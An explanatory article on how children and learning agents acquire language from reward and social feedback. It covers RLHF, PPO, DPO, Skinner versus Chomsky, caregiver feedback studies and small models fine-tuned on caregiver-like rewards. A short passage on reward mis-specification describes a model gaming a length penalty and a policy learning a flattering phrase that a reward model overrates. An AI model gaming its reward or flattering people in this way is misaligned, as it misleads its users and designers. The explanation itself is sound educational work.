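# How Learning Agents Acquire Language from Reward and Social Feedback

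## What does it mean to learn language from reward or social feedback?

A learner acquires language from reward when it says something, or acts on something it hears, and then adjusts its behaviour according to how well that went. Social feedback is another person's reaction that shows whether the attempt worked, such as a nod, a puzzled "what?" or the cup of milk a child asked for. The learner may be a child, a simulated agent in a small artificial world, or a language model, which is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next word of a text.

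Researchers have taken the reward from five main sources:

- a caregiver's response, such as a reply that shows a child that the parent understood;
- success at a task, as when an agent hears "fetch the red key" and fetches it;
- a partner's understanding, as when a listener picks out the object that the speaker had in mind;
- a rater's approval, as when a person compares two replies from a chatbot and marks one as better;
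- a checked answer, as when a program compares a model's answer to a sum with the known result.

Computational models of child language convert social feedback into numerical rewards. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025), for example, the learner gets a high score if a listener understands it and a low score if communication breaks down. Social feedback is broader than reward, though, because some reactions contain more information than a score. A parent who hears "he goed home" and replies "yes, he went home" confirms the message and also supplies the right form.

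### Prediction and reward

Language models are usually trained without reward or social feedback. The model reads "the cat sat on the" and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. Training then raises the probability of the word that did follow, "mat". Stöpler and colleagues point out two oddities of this procedure as an account of human learning. The model only predicts text that another agent wrote, and it predicts one small unit at a time, always given the correct preceding text (teacher forcing). Training never uses text that the model generates itself.

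A learner trained by reward produces an utterance from its own repertoire, then receives a score but no correction. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that imitation adjusts the model token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), whereas training on human feedback works on whole responses and indicates which are better without specifying the one the model should give.

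Reward gives a learner little information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) calculates that if a model tries a question k times and learns only whether each answer was right, it receives at most k bits of information about the task. A written example answer contains far more. But all the information in the reward is relevant to the task, while much of the example is incidental wording, and the learner has no way to tell which parts matter.

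The difference can affect what a model carries over to new situations. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues, who trained models to follow written directions through city streets. Training used compass directions, and the test switched to "left" and "right". In the text-only version, accuracy per step started at 80.8%. Training on reward raised it to 91.8%, while training on correct examples lowered it to 1.3%. The models had already been trained on a great deal of text, so the result concerns how reward adapts language a model already has and does not show that reward could have taught the language.

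Researchers are interested in reward partly because learning by prediction requires so much text. Stöpler and colleagues estimate that today's large models train on about 10 trillion words, while most children hear no more than 100 million by the age of 12. Interaction might explain some of that gap, but so might many other differences between a child and a network that reads text.

### A speaker with two words

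Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with reward. Its central object is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each word or action in a situation. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, but we can see how learning proceeds in a much smaller policy.

In a simple example, a speaker has two words, A and B, and its policy consists of two raw scores, or logits, both equal to 0. The probability of each word is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity for both words, so each word has a probability of 0.5. McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), a lecture on learners of this type, also starts with equal scores and so equal probabilities.

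The speaker says A and receives a reward of 1. A policy gradient method now makes the sampled word more probable in proportion to the reward. The simplest version, REINFORCE, uses this rule:

change in logits = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the chosen word

The gradient is the direction in which to move the logits so that the chosen word becomes more likely. For A it is 1 − p(A) on A's own logit and −p(B) on B's, which makes (0.5, −0.5). With a step size of 1 and no baseline, the logits go from (0, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the new probability of A is

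e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73.

If the speaker says A a second time and receives another reward of 1, the probability rises to about 0.82. This increase is smaller than the first because the probability was already closer to 1.

Suppose the listener likes both words equally and gives a reward of 1 for either. Without a baseline, a speaker that happens to say A still raises its probability of saying A to 0.73, only because it chose A first. Had it said B, it would have moved just as far toward B. These updates average out to zero over many trials, but any one speaker may drift a long way first. Subtracting a baseline, typically the average reward, removes much of this noise without changing the average update. Here the baseline would be 1, so the speaker's probabilities would not change.

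A baseline also lets a learner learn from failure. With a baseline of 0.5, a reward of 0 for A lowers its probability to about 0.38, and B gains what A loses. This works well with two words, but with fifty thousand, a low reward for one word spreads the freed probability over all the others and barely indicates which one was right. A learner would benefit most from being told the answer in this case.

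Real utterances have many words but usually receive one reward. Suppose the speaker now says two words in a row to a listener who attends only to the first. It says "A B" and receives 1, and the update raises the probability of A in first place and of B in second place, although B did not contribute to the reward. Working out which word or choice earned the reward is the problem of credit assignment. Simple methods do not attempt it. *REAL* (2026) notes that it is common to treat the whole text as a single action, because the score arrives only when the text is complete. The speaker can still learn this way, but it needs many samples. "A A" earns as much as "A B", so over time the updates to the second word cancel out while those to the first accumulate. More elaborate methods train a second network, the value function, to estimate after each token how much reward is still to come, and they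 give more credit to tokens that raise this estimate.

### From a person's approval to a reward

When an answer can be checked, it immediately receives a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR). Human approval is harder to use because people cannot rate every reply a model produces in training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons between pairs of replies and train a reward model to predict the raters' choices.

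The standard reward model gives each reply a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the reward model scores one reply a point higher than another, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is 73%, and equal scores mean even odds. Training raises the score of the reply the rater chose relative to the other. The trained reward model then replaces the rater, and a policy gradient method uses its scores to train the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

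The policy gradient method is often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. PPO compares each sampled token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled, and stops pushing once the ratio passes a set bound in the desired direction. If the two-word speaker had taken its step as a series of small updates, a 20% bound would have ended the push on A once its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6. The speaker would then have needed to produce new samples to raise it further.

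PPO's bound applies to each batch, and many small moves can still add up to a long journey. For this reason RLHF usually includes a KL penalty as well, a deduction that grows as the trained policy departs from the policy it started from. The quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the utterances that the trained policy produces and average the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), the new probability of each utterance y over its old one. The result is zero when the two policies agree and large when the new policy favours things that the old one hardly ever said. In practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually lands at the end of the text while the penalty falls on each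 token along the way.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the trained policy's utterances, so they combine into one average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β, and the two parts of that expression merge into the logarithm of π(y) over π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), where exp(x) means e^x. Divide the terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) by their sum, Z, and they form a proper set of probabilities. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between π and that set, apart from a constant. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is

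π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In words: take the starting probability of each utterance, multiply it by exp(reward / β), and normalise so that the results sum to 1.

For the two-word speaker, with a reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and β = 1, the formula gives A a probability of 0.73. The same figure appeared earlier as a first step, but here it is the optimum. The objective at this probability is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for staying at even odds. Always saying A earns the full reward but scores only 0.31 after the penalty is subtracted. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the best policy say A more than 99.99% of the time.

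Under the formula, an utterance that starts with zero probability keeps it, whatever reward it would have earned. Even without a KL penalty, a learner gets rewards only for what it says, so it needs some competence before reward can improve it. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for telling stories. The model previously trained on only 20 million words still scored almost zero at the end, while models trained on more words improved.

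Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. The formula that gives the best policy for a reward can be solved for the reward, which equals β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that cancels when two replies to the same question are compared. DPO puts this expression into the preference formula and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. But the pairs often come from other models or from earlier versions of the learner, and Lambert mentions this as one possible reason why DPO can perform worse than methods that score the learner's own current attempts. He also notes that many developers now switch off the KL penalty when the reward comes from checking the answer.

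### Three kinds of competence

Whether any of this counts as learning language depends on what it means to know a language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) separates formal competence, the knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. Formal competence covers the sounds and forms of words, their dictionary meanings, and the grammar that joins them. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), functional competence lets speakers achieve goals and may draw on non-linguistic abilities.

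That leaves accurate assertion, which is saying what is true with no more confidence than the evidence supports. It is considered separately because a false statement can still achieve a speaker's goal. The false claim "This car has never been in an accident" is grammatical and may sell the car. A toddler's "milk gone" is ungrammatical, but it is true and gets the cup refilled.

A reward can teach any of the three without the others, because it encourages improvement only in what affects the score. In a reference game, for example, a speaker sees a target, such as one picture among several, and sends a message, and both players receive a reward if the listener picks the target. The design goes back to the signalling game of the philosopher David Lewis, in which the messages have no meaning at first. The players get the same reward whether the listener finds the right picture from "ball red"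 or "the red ball", so word order affects the reward only when it prevents a mistake. Similarly, when Mayer Martins and colleagues trained models with feedback on stories, the models that had seen more text told stories that their judge rated more highly, but scores on most tests of formal competence hardly changed for the model that had seen the most. A rater who cannot check a claim may also approve of a confident falsehood.

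A reward is mis-specified when it differs enough from what the designers wanted that some unintended behaviour maximises it. Stöpler and colleagues foresaw this problem in their own design, which rewarded a speaker for summarising a passage so that a listener could answer questions about it. Reciting the entire passage would have been the surest way to earn the reward, so they added a penalty for length. The speaker then maximised the new reward by leaving out function words such as "the" and "of". Mis-specification differs from an ordinary failure to learn because a better learner does worse at what the designers wanted.

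The closed-form solution shows that a small error in the reward model can greatly change the policy's behavior. Suppose that a model opens one reply in a thousand with a certain flattering phrase, and that the reward model overrates those replies by one point and scores all others equally. At β = 0.1, the best policy uses the phrase in about 96% of replies. At β = 1, it does so in fewer than three in a thousand, but a penalty that strong would equally limit the effect of a deserved one-point improvement. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) recommends the KL term to help prevent unnatural language that the reward model scores highly. The term does help, but it works by limiting how far the policy can change to increase its reward, whether or not that reward is accurate.

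## Do children learn from how others respond to their speech?

Parents react to their children's speech all day. They don't give it scores, but a reaction works as a reward if it makes the child more likely to say the same kind of thing again. The psychologist B. F. Skinner built a theory of language on this idea in the 1950s. Most linguists came to reject it, partly because parents hardly seem to correct grammar. Experiments have since provided fairly good evidence that reactions shape babbling. The evidence that they shape grammar is weaker and comes mostly from recorded conversations, which make it hard to tell what caused a change in the child's speech.

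### Skinner's theory and Chomsky's review

Skinner worked mainly with rats and pigeons. In his standard experiment, a hungry rat presses a bar, a food pellet drops, and the rat then presses the bar more often. The pellet is called a reinforcer, and this type of learning is called operant conditioning. If the pellet comes only when a light flashes, the rat learns to press only then. An experimenter can also shape complicated behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it.

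Skinner (1957), in *Verbal Behavior*, extended this scheme to speech. Verbal behaviour differs from other behaviour, on his account, because it works through a listener. Reaching for the salt gets the salt directly, whereas "pass me the salt" gets it only if someone else acts. He classified utterances by what prompts them and what reinforces them:

- a mand is a request or command, which a want prompts and the thing requested reinforces;
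- a tact names or describes something in the speaker's surroundings, such as a passing dog;
- an echoic response repeats what someone has just said;
- a textual response reads a written word aloud;
- an intraverbal response answers other words without copying them, as "four" answers "two plus two".

Approval, attention or thanks typically reinforce every class on the list except the mand. The same word can belong to any class. *Analyzing the Functional Interdependence of Verbal Behavior with Multiaxial Radar Charts* repeats Skinner's example of "fire", which may be an order to a firing squad, a report of a blaze or the completion of "ready, aim". So a child who can name a toy may not have learned to ask for it. Skinner thought the child could learn to do so by asking an adult for the word, echoing it and getting the toy.

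Skinner explained grammar with a further class, the autoclitic, which covers words and patterns that modify or arrange the rest of what a speaker says. The introduction to the 2020 edition of his book gives the example of the frame "X tickled Y", in which the position before the verb marks who did the tickling. It also describes automatic reinforcement, which does not depend on a parent's response. Someone picking out a tune on an unfamiliar harp can hear when the notes are getting closer, and a child who knows how a word sounds can improve in the same way.

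Skinner's basic quantity was the strength of a response, meaning its probability in given circumstances. These probabilities make up what is now called a policy, and reinforcement changes them much as reward changed the two-word speaker's policy.

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought Skinner's account of language only looked like laboratory science. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) accepts that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings in experiments with rats in a box, but argues that they lose those meanings outside it. Skinner held that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the viewer might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Tilted", and Skinner could only reply that some other property was in control. The observer identifies the property only after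 hearing the remark, so the theory cannot predict what the viewer will say. Chomsky adds that he has often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", though neither the man nor the city has ever stimulated him.

Chomsky's other main complaint was that Skinner left out the learner. To predict what a complex organism will do, one normally needs to know how it processes information, which depends on inborn structure and maturation as well as experience. Chomsky wanted to study what built-in structure a system would need to work out a grammar from the data available to a child. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* sets out the textbook example, which is how English forms questions. From "The boy will win" and "Will the boy win?" a child might conclude that the speaker moves the auxiliary verb to the front. Applied to "The boy who can swim will win", that rule could yield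 "Can the boy who swim will win?", which is wrong. The correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence, and Chomsky's followers argue that children know it without having heard enough evidence for it.

The complaint about vague terms barely applies to a trained network, because its designers define the inputs, outputs and reward in advance. It still matters for claims about children, because almost any reaction can look like a reward once the behaviour has increased. The complaint about the learner's own structure applies to both, because when reward makes one sentence more probable, the way the learner represents sentences determines which others also become more probable.

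### Do parents correct grammar?

According to *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017), Chomsky also thought it unlikely that parents carry out the slow, careful shaping that Skinner's theory needs. E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof made the issue more pressing. Suppose a family of languages differs only in how many times a speaker may say "very" before "good". One allows it once, another up to twice, and so on, and one has no limit. A child hears only correct sentences from one of these languages. If the child always assumes that the longest string heard so far is the limit, it will never settle on the language without one. If it wrongly decides at some point that there is no limit, hearing "you can't say that" once would expose the mistake, but no correct sentence ever will.

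Gold showed that no learner is guaranteed to find the right language in such a family from correct sentences alone. A learner can be guaranteed to find it if it also receives information about what is ungrammatical, which linguists call negative evidence.

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for negative evidence in transcripts of three young children talking with their parents. They found that the parents' approval depended much more on whether a statement was true than on whether it was grammatical. A child who points at a cow and says "that a cow" will probably hear "yes", while one who says "that is a horse" will probably hear "no". The parents were also no more likely to respond with understanding when a sentence was grammatical.

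This finding is awkward for any theory of learning from reward. If approval is equally common after "that a cow" and "that's a cow", it doesn't consistently favour either form. Reward can therefore teach grammar only if some other reaction depends on whether the child's sentence is grammatical.

Later researchers did find such reactions. For example, parents repeated or queried faulty sentences slightly more often than good ones. Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that these reactions were too weak to be useful. He estimated that a child would have to say the same sentence at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. He also pointed out that no such reaction occurred for all children, at all ages and for all types of error, and that some of the differences were artefacts. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so when they repeat a child's sentence exactly,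 that sentence is usually grammatical.

Such large numbers can arise when parents rephrase ungrammatical sentences only somewhat more often than grammatical ones. Suppose a parent rephrases 20% of a child's ungrammatical sentences and 12% of the grammatical ones. A child who starts undecided about a sentence that is in fact ungrammatical would need to say it about 115 times before the evidence, on average, favoured "ungrammatical" by 20 to 1.

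Children rarely need to work out whether one exact sentence is grammatical. A child who keeps leaving out "a" can learn from reactions to hundreds of different sentences, which makes a weak signal much more useful. But credit assignment is also harder, because each of those sentences has other features that might have caused the reaction.

Children may also be able to learn without correction. Gold's proof leaves out how often sentences occur, and a learner that tracks frequencies can treat the absence of a pattern as evidence against it. English speakers say both "I gave the hat to her" and "I gave her the hat", but *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* notes that "donate" allows only the first pattern. A child who often hears "donate" but never hears it in the second pattern has some reason not to use it that way.

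Ambridge (2012), in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, tested two explanations of how children learn to avoid words such as "unclose" by asking 36 children and 18 adults to rate how acceptable such words were. Across 48 verbs, people found the ungrammatical "un-" form less acceptable when the plain verb ("close") was more common, which is called entrenchment, and when an alternative ("open") was more common, which is called pre-emption. Neither process requires a parent to react to what the child says. This weakens the argument that children must receive negative evidence, though they might still benefit from it.

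### Experiments on babbling

Babbling is better for testing the effects of reward, because an experimenter can control how adults react to it. Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West ran such a test in 2003, inspired by cowbirds. Female cowbirds move a wing when a male sings a song they prefer, which encourages him to sing it again.

The human version of the experiment, as Sturdy and Nicoladis describe it, involved mothers and their eight-month-old infants. They had half an hour to get used to the setting, followed by ten minutes of ordinary observation, ten in which the mothers responded on instruction, and ten in which the responses stopped. When responding on instruction, mothers in both groups smiled and moved towards the infant without speaking. Mothers in the contingent group did this when the infant vocalised, while those in the comparison group did it at times unrelated to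 the infant's sounds. Infants in the contingent group produced more vocalisations, and more advanced ones. Since they had no speech to copy while the mothers were responding, this is good evidence that the timing of a social reaction can reinforce babbling.

In 2008, Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade added speech to the mothers' responses. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022) reports that mothers of nine-month-olds answered babbling with either a full, resonant vowel or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Infants who heard vowels produced more vowels, and infants who heard words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Infants did not adopt their mother's patterns when her sounds were not timed to their babbling. Terrace and colleagues think the infants could probably make these sounds already, so the responses changed how often they used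 them. But reward alone would not explain why the two groups changed in different ways, so the content of the reply mattered as well as its timing.

*Did I just do that?* (Keren-Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues, 2021) removed the adult's response. Infants of about six and a half months spent five minutes in front of a tablet. For 30 infants, any voiced sound of suitable pitch and loudness made a coloured shape appear within 160 milliseconds, and the shape kept moving until the sound ended. Another 30 infants each watched a replay of the shapes produced by one infant in the first group.

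The planned comparison showed no effect. Infants who controlled the shapes made 29 sounds on average and those who watched replays made 24, but the difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each infant vocalised when playing alone (p = 0.90). They then looked at changes within the session. Infants who controlled the shapes made 64% of their sounds in the second half, compared with 48% in the replay group. Twenty-five of the 30 infants who controlled the shapes became more vocal, compared with 14 of the 29 who watched replays.

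That is what learning would look like, and the paper presents it as the main result. However, the researchers thought of this test only after exploring the data from ten infants in the experimental group. The pattern held when they left those infants out, but the finding still needs a replication that plans the test in advance. The social version is also open to dispute. Keren-Portnoy and colleagues mention a study by Fagan and Doveikis that did not find more mature vocalising in response to adult speech.

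They also describe an earlier experiment in which infants of six to eight months learned to move an arm to set off lights and sounds. Delaying the lights and sounds by one or two seconds reduced learning, and a three-second delay prevented it. Infants may be capable of credit assignment only when the reward is almost immediate.

Adults at home do often respond this quickly. In 2014, Anne Warlaumont and colleagues reported a feedback loop in which adults answered speech-like sounds more often than cries or laughter (by 6.5 percentage points), and infants were more likely to make another speech-like sound after an answer (by 3.6 points). *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2022) repeated the analysis on transcripts and found a difference of about 13 points for the adults but only 1 for the children. *Exploratory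 dynamics of vocal foraging during infant-caregiver communication* (Ritwika, Pretzer and colleagues, 2020) used day-long recordings and found that infants vocalised again sooner after an adult had responded. These differences in children's behaviour are small for any one exchange, but they could add up over many thousands if the adults' responses cause them.

Warlaumont and Megan Finnegan built a model in 2016 that shows how a crude reward could lead to syllables. A network of simulated neurons controls muscles that open and close the mouth of an artificial vocal tract. The model receives a reward when it makes a sound that stands out more to the ear than its previous ones. The reward raises the level of simulated dopamine, which strengthens connections between neurons that have just fired in sequence. Over time the model produces more syllables with both a consonant and a vowel. Rhythmically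 opening and closing the mouth happens to make sounds that stand out, so the reward favors these syllables even though it isn't defined in terms of them.

The reward in this model could stand for an adult's attention or for the infant's own interest in striking sounds. Infants vocalise even without an audience, and Terrace and colleagues suggest that they often do it just to hear themselves, so curiosity may be a motive too. The model shows that reward could be enough to increase syllables, but not that infants learn them this way.

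### "Hm?" and other reactions to grammar

Once children speak in sentences, adults can respond to an error with a corrected version. When a child says "he goed home", for example, an adult might reply "yes, he went home". Hiller's thesis is on such reformulations, which Hiller describes as a way to mark an error while presenting its correction. In a 2003 study, Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark examined reformulations in five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated errors more often than they repeated correct sentences, and did so at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax. The children often repeated the corrected part or said "yeah" before going on, and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

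Reformulations largely solve the problem of credit assignment. The child knows what they meant, so if the parent's sentence means the same thing, any difference in form shows where the error is. But a reformulation is also an ordinary correct sentence, heard while the child is paying attention, so the child might learn from it without noticing any correction.

Adults can reformulate a child's utterance only if they understand it. Nikolaus and colleagues therefore focus on communicative feedback, which signals whether communication succeeded without correcting the wording. A prompt reply is a positive signal, while silence or a clarification request such as "what?" is a negative one. They consider communicative feedback a better candidate than correction for a universal mechanism of language learning, because all conversation depends on it and researchers have observed prompt replies and clarification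 requests in a range of cultures.

Their 2022 study tested whether these signals depend on how intelligible a child is. They analyzed 367,774 exchanges from CHILDES, a public archive of child conversations, covering 326 children aged 10 to 48 months. Each exchange consisted of a child's utterance, the caregiver's response, if any, within a second, and the child's next utterance. The odds of a prompt response were about 2.2 times higher when the child's utterance was intelligible. After an intelligible utterance, the odds that the next one was also intelligible were about 1.5 times higher if the caregiver had responded. When caregivers responded, they were more likely to ask for clarification if the utterance was unintelligible, and children's speech became more intelligible after such requests. But there were only 2,235 clarification requests, fewer than one in 150 exchanges.

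*Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (2023), by the same three authors, found that caregivers were more likely to acknowledge grammatical utterances and to ask for clarification after ungrammatical ones. Children's next utterances were also more grammatical after negative signals. These results go against Brown and Hanlon's conclusion that understanding does not depend on grammar. The later study was much larger, so it could detect differences too small to show up in Brown and Hanlon's transcripts of three children.

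Fourtassi (2026) gives an example in a set of slides. A child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?", and the child says "I need some milk". The caregiver doesn't mention the missing subject, so the child has to find the problem unaided, which probably works only if the child already uses "I" some of the time. Clarification requests can help a child choose between forms they already know, but cannot supply a new one.

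Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi turned this into a general account in *Communicative Feedback in language acquisition* (2023). In their account, a child tries to express something with the language it has, then looks for explicit or implicit signs that the other person understood. Because the child wants to be understood, it tends to repeat what worked and to revise or avoid what did not. Forms that follow the conventions of the language should succeed more often, so the child moves towards them over time.

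Communicative feedback avoids part of the problem that Brown and Hanlon raised. A parent who says "no, that's a cow" rejects the child's claim but shows that they understood it, so the reply is still positive communicative feedback. The remaining weakness is that children can be understood even when their sentences are ungrammatical. A child who says "need some milk" usually gets milk. As children become easier to understand, they should learn less and less from communicative feedback about the errors that remain.

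### How much does feedback explain?

Sturdy and Nicoladis think researchers gave up on operant conditioning too soon and then reinvented it under other names. One example is ontogenetic ritualisation, in which an infant who is often picked up comes to raise its arms as a request. Parents reinforce the gesture by smiling and picking the infant up. Another example is a child in a Norwegian-English family who apparently mixed the languages more with the parent who showed understanding of both than with the parent who acted puzzled by the "wrong" one. The same explanation did not work for French-English children in Montreal. Sturdy and Nicoladis do not claim that conditioning explains all of language, and they allow that questions may require something specific to humans. They want researchers to rule out conditioning before proposing a new explanation.

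Their evidence is strongest for infancy, where the babbling experiments support them. Elsewhere they mostly show that a finding is compatible with conditioning, and Chomsky's objection applies again. If a smile, a reply, a puzzled look and the infant's own voice can all be reinforcers, it is hard to think of a conversation that would count against the theory. It is also not obvious why conditioning should be the default explanation, since learning from the frequency of what one hears is just as simple, and Ambridge's results suggest that children learn this way.

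This feedback is also poorly suited to teaching grammar. A listener may say "What?" because the sentence was malformed, the child mumbled or there was background noise. Even when the child did make an error, "What?" doesn't identify it, and it may be only one missing sound. Sturdy and Nicoladis also note that in some societies parents do not speak directly to children until the children begin to talk, yet all typically developing children learn to speak. So direct replies from parents cannot be necessary for a child's first words, although siblings and others may provide some of the same feedback.

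The effects of feedback are also hard to separate from those of input. Parents who respond more also talk more, and many of their responses contain the words and forms the child needs. Lopez, Walle and colleagues (2020), in *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary*, recorded 53 infants of about 13 months at home. Caregivers reported larger spoken vocabularies for infants who produced more well-formed syllables and whose sounds they more often imitated or built on. The replies might have helped, but an infant who is ahead in speech also gives adults more to imitate.

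In a corpus, a child's speech can improve after a clarification request even if the child learned nothing from it. Caregivers tend to ask "what?" after an unusually bad utterance, and the next one would probably be closer to the child's normal standard even if the caregiver had said nothing. Some of the improvement could be this regression to the mean. The child may also repeat the utterance more carefully, using grammar it already knew. Nikolaus and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the immediate follow-up and that any gain might not last, though they add that some learning could appear only later.

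Experimenters can control when children are asked for clarification. *The prompt hypothesis*, for example, put two clarification requests into conversations with two- and four-year-olds every 60 seconds and compared shifts from wrong to right with shifts from right to wrong. This removes the caregiver's choice of when to ask, but a corrected next sentence is still weak evidence of lasting learning. To measure lasting learning, researchers would need to vary the feedback children receive over months while keeping the language they hear the same, which is hardly possible in a real family. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* cites this difficulty as its reason for using language models, which can be trained on a fixed body of text and also given caregiver-like rewards.

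## Does feedback improve the words and grammar of small language models?

Small language models produce somewhat more grammatical sentences after training on certain kinds of caregiver-like feedback. In tests, however, they mostly get no better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so it is unclear whether they have learned any new grammar. Feedback has improved their conversation and storytelling more, although in some of these studies the same model both gave the rewards and scored the results.

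### Separating feedback from input

Researchers can vary the feedback a language model gets while holding its input fixed. They train a small model to predict child-directed speech (what caregivers say to children) and keep a copy as the input-only baseline. They then train the model further, or fine-tune it, on a reward. If the fine-tuned model has better grammar than the baseline, the fine-tuning must be responsible, because both models were trained on the same text.

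Parents cannot realistically respond to hundreds of thousands of sentences from a neural network, so researchers use a reward model in their place. They take conversations from the CHILDES archive, label the caregivers' responses automatically, and train the reward model to predict the response from the child's utterance. The procedure follows RLHF but uses caregivers' responses instead of raters' choices.

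Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi used this design to study clarification requests in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*. Their reward model estimated whether a caregiver would respond to an utterance with a clarification request such as "hm?", and fine-tuning taught the language model to avoid utterances that would prompt one. The fine-tuned models produced more grammatical utterances than the baseline, but their scores on minimal-pair tests did not improve.

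A minimal-pair test shows the model two nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping", and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. BLiMP is the best-known collection of such pairs for English, and Zorro is a version that uses only words found in CHILDES.

Grading the sentences a model produces freely is harder because there is no predetermined correct sentence to compare them with. Fourtassi's *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* describes a classifier that can grade them. The classifier is a language model trained to reproduce three people's judgements of whether the utterances in 20 transcripts were grammatical in context. It is not used to compute the reward. If it were, a model could score well just by learning the classifier's quirks.

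### Four kinds of caregiver response

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used the same design to compare several kinds of feedback. Their models were two-layer versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had read 0.1 million, 1 million or 10 million words of caregiver speech. Each reward model predicted one feature of the caregiver's response:

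- communicative feedback, which they divided into acknowledgments ("okay") and clarification requests ("what?");
- structural alignment, meaning that the caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern, perhaps with other words;
- semantic contingency, meaning that the response stays close to what the child said in meaning;
- affective feedback, meaning that the response sounds warm or approving.

They repeated the training with different random starting points and sampled up to 10,000 utterances from each run. The table shows how much the estimated probability that an utterance is grammatical changed from the baseline, after adjusting for its length and made-up words.

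| Reward | 1M words | 10M words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Clarification requests | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgments | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

With the best reward, about 8 more utterances in every 100 were grammatical for models trained on 1 million words, and 6 more for models trained on 10 million. The effect of acknowledgments was too small to distinguish from chance. Models trained on only 0.1 million words produced so many non-words that the comparison was of little use. The two rewards that reduced grammaticality are useful controls because they show that whether fine-tuning improves grammar depends on what it rewards.

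Structural alignment probably works because caregivers seldom copy a child's faulty pattern. Liu and colleagues measured alignment by labelling each word with its class (noun, verb and so on) and listing the pairs of neighbouring classes in each utterance. The score is the number of pairs that the child's and caregiver's utterances share, divided by the number of pairs in the utterance that has more. If a child says "he eats an apple" and the caregiver answers "she wants a banana", both utterances contain pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun, so the score is 1. If the child says "he eats apple" and the caregiver answers "he eats an apple", they share only one pair out of three, so the score is 0.33. A missing word therefore tends to lower the score even when the caregiver has understood perfectly and hasn't objected.

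Calculated this way, the reward may not penalize errors in agreement. "He eat an apple" has the same sequence of word classes as the correct sentence, at least if the labels are as broad as "verb", so the error doesn't lower the reward. A model could learn from this reward to stop leaving words out without learning that verbs agree with their subjects. One of the few ungrammatical utterances that Liu and colleagues print from this condition is "we are a good boy", which has every word in place but the wrong agreement.

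The result for semantic contingency was the opposite of what they had expected. They had reasoned that a caregiver who stays on topic has understood the child, and that understanding is more likely when the child's sentence is well formed. But they measured contingency by how similar the two utterances were in meaning, and the most similar response is a reformulation. When a child says "he a lion" and the caregiver replies "he's a lion", the meanings are almost the same, so the child's faulty utterance scores very high. If the child says "I want to go outside" and the caregiver replies "after lunch", the caregiver has understood just as well, but the child's utterance scores low because the reply means something different. A reward model trained on such scores may learn to favour the errors that parents tend to rephrase.

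Liu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it. It fits their examples of ungrammatical utterances from this condition, such as "he a lion" and "a big flower red", which a parent could easily understand and correct. One could test it directly by removing reformulations from the reward model's training data and checking whether the harm disappears.

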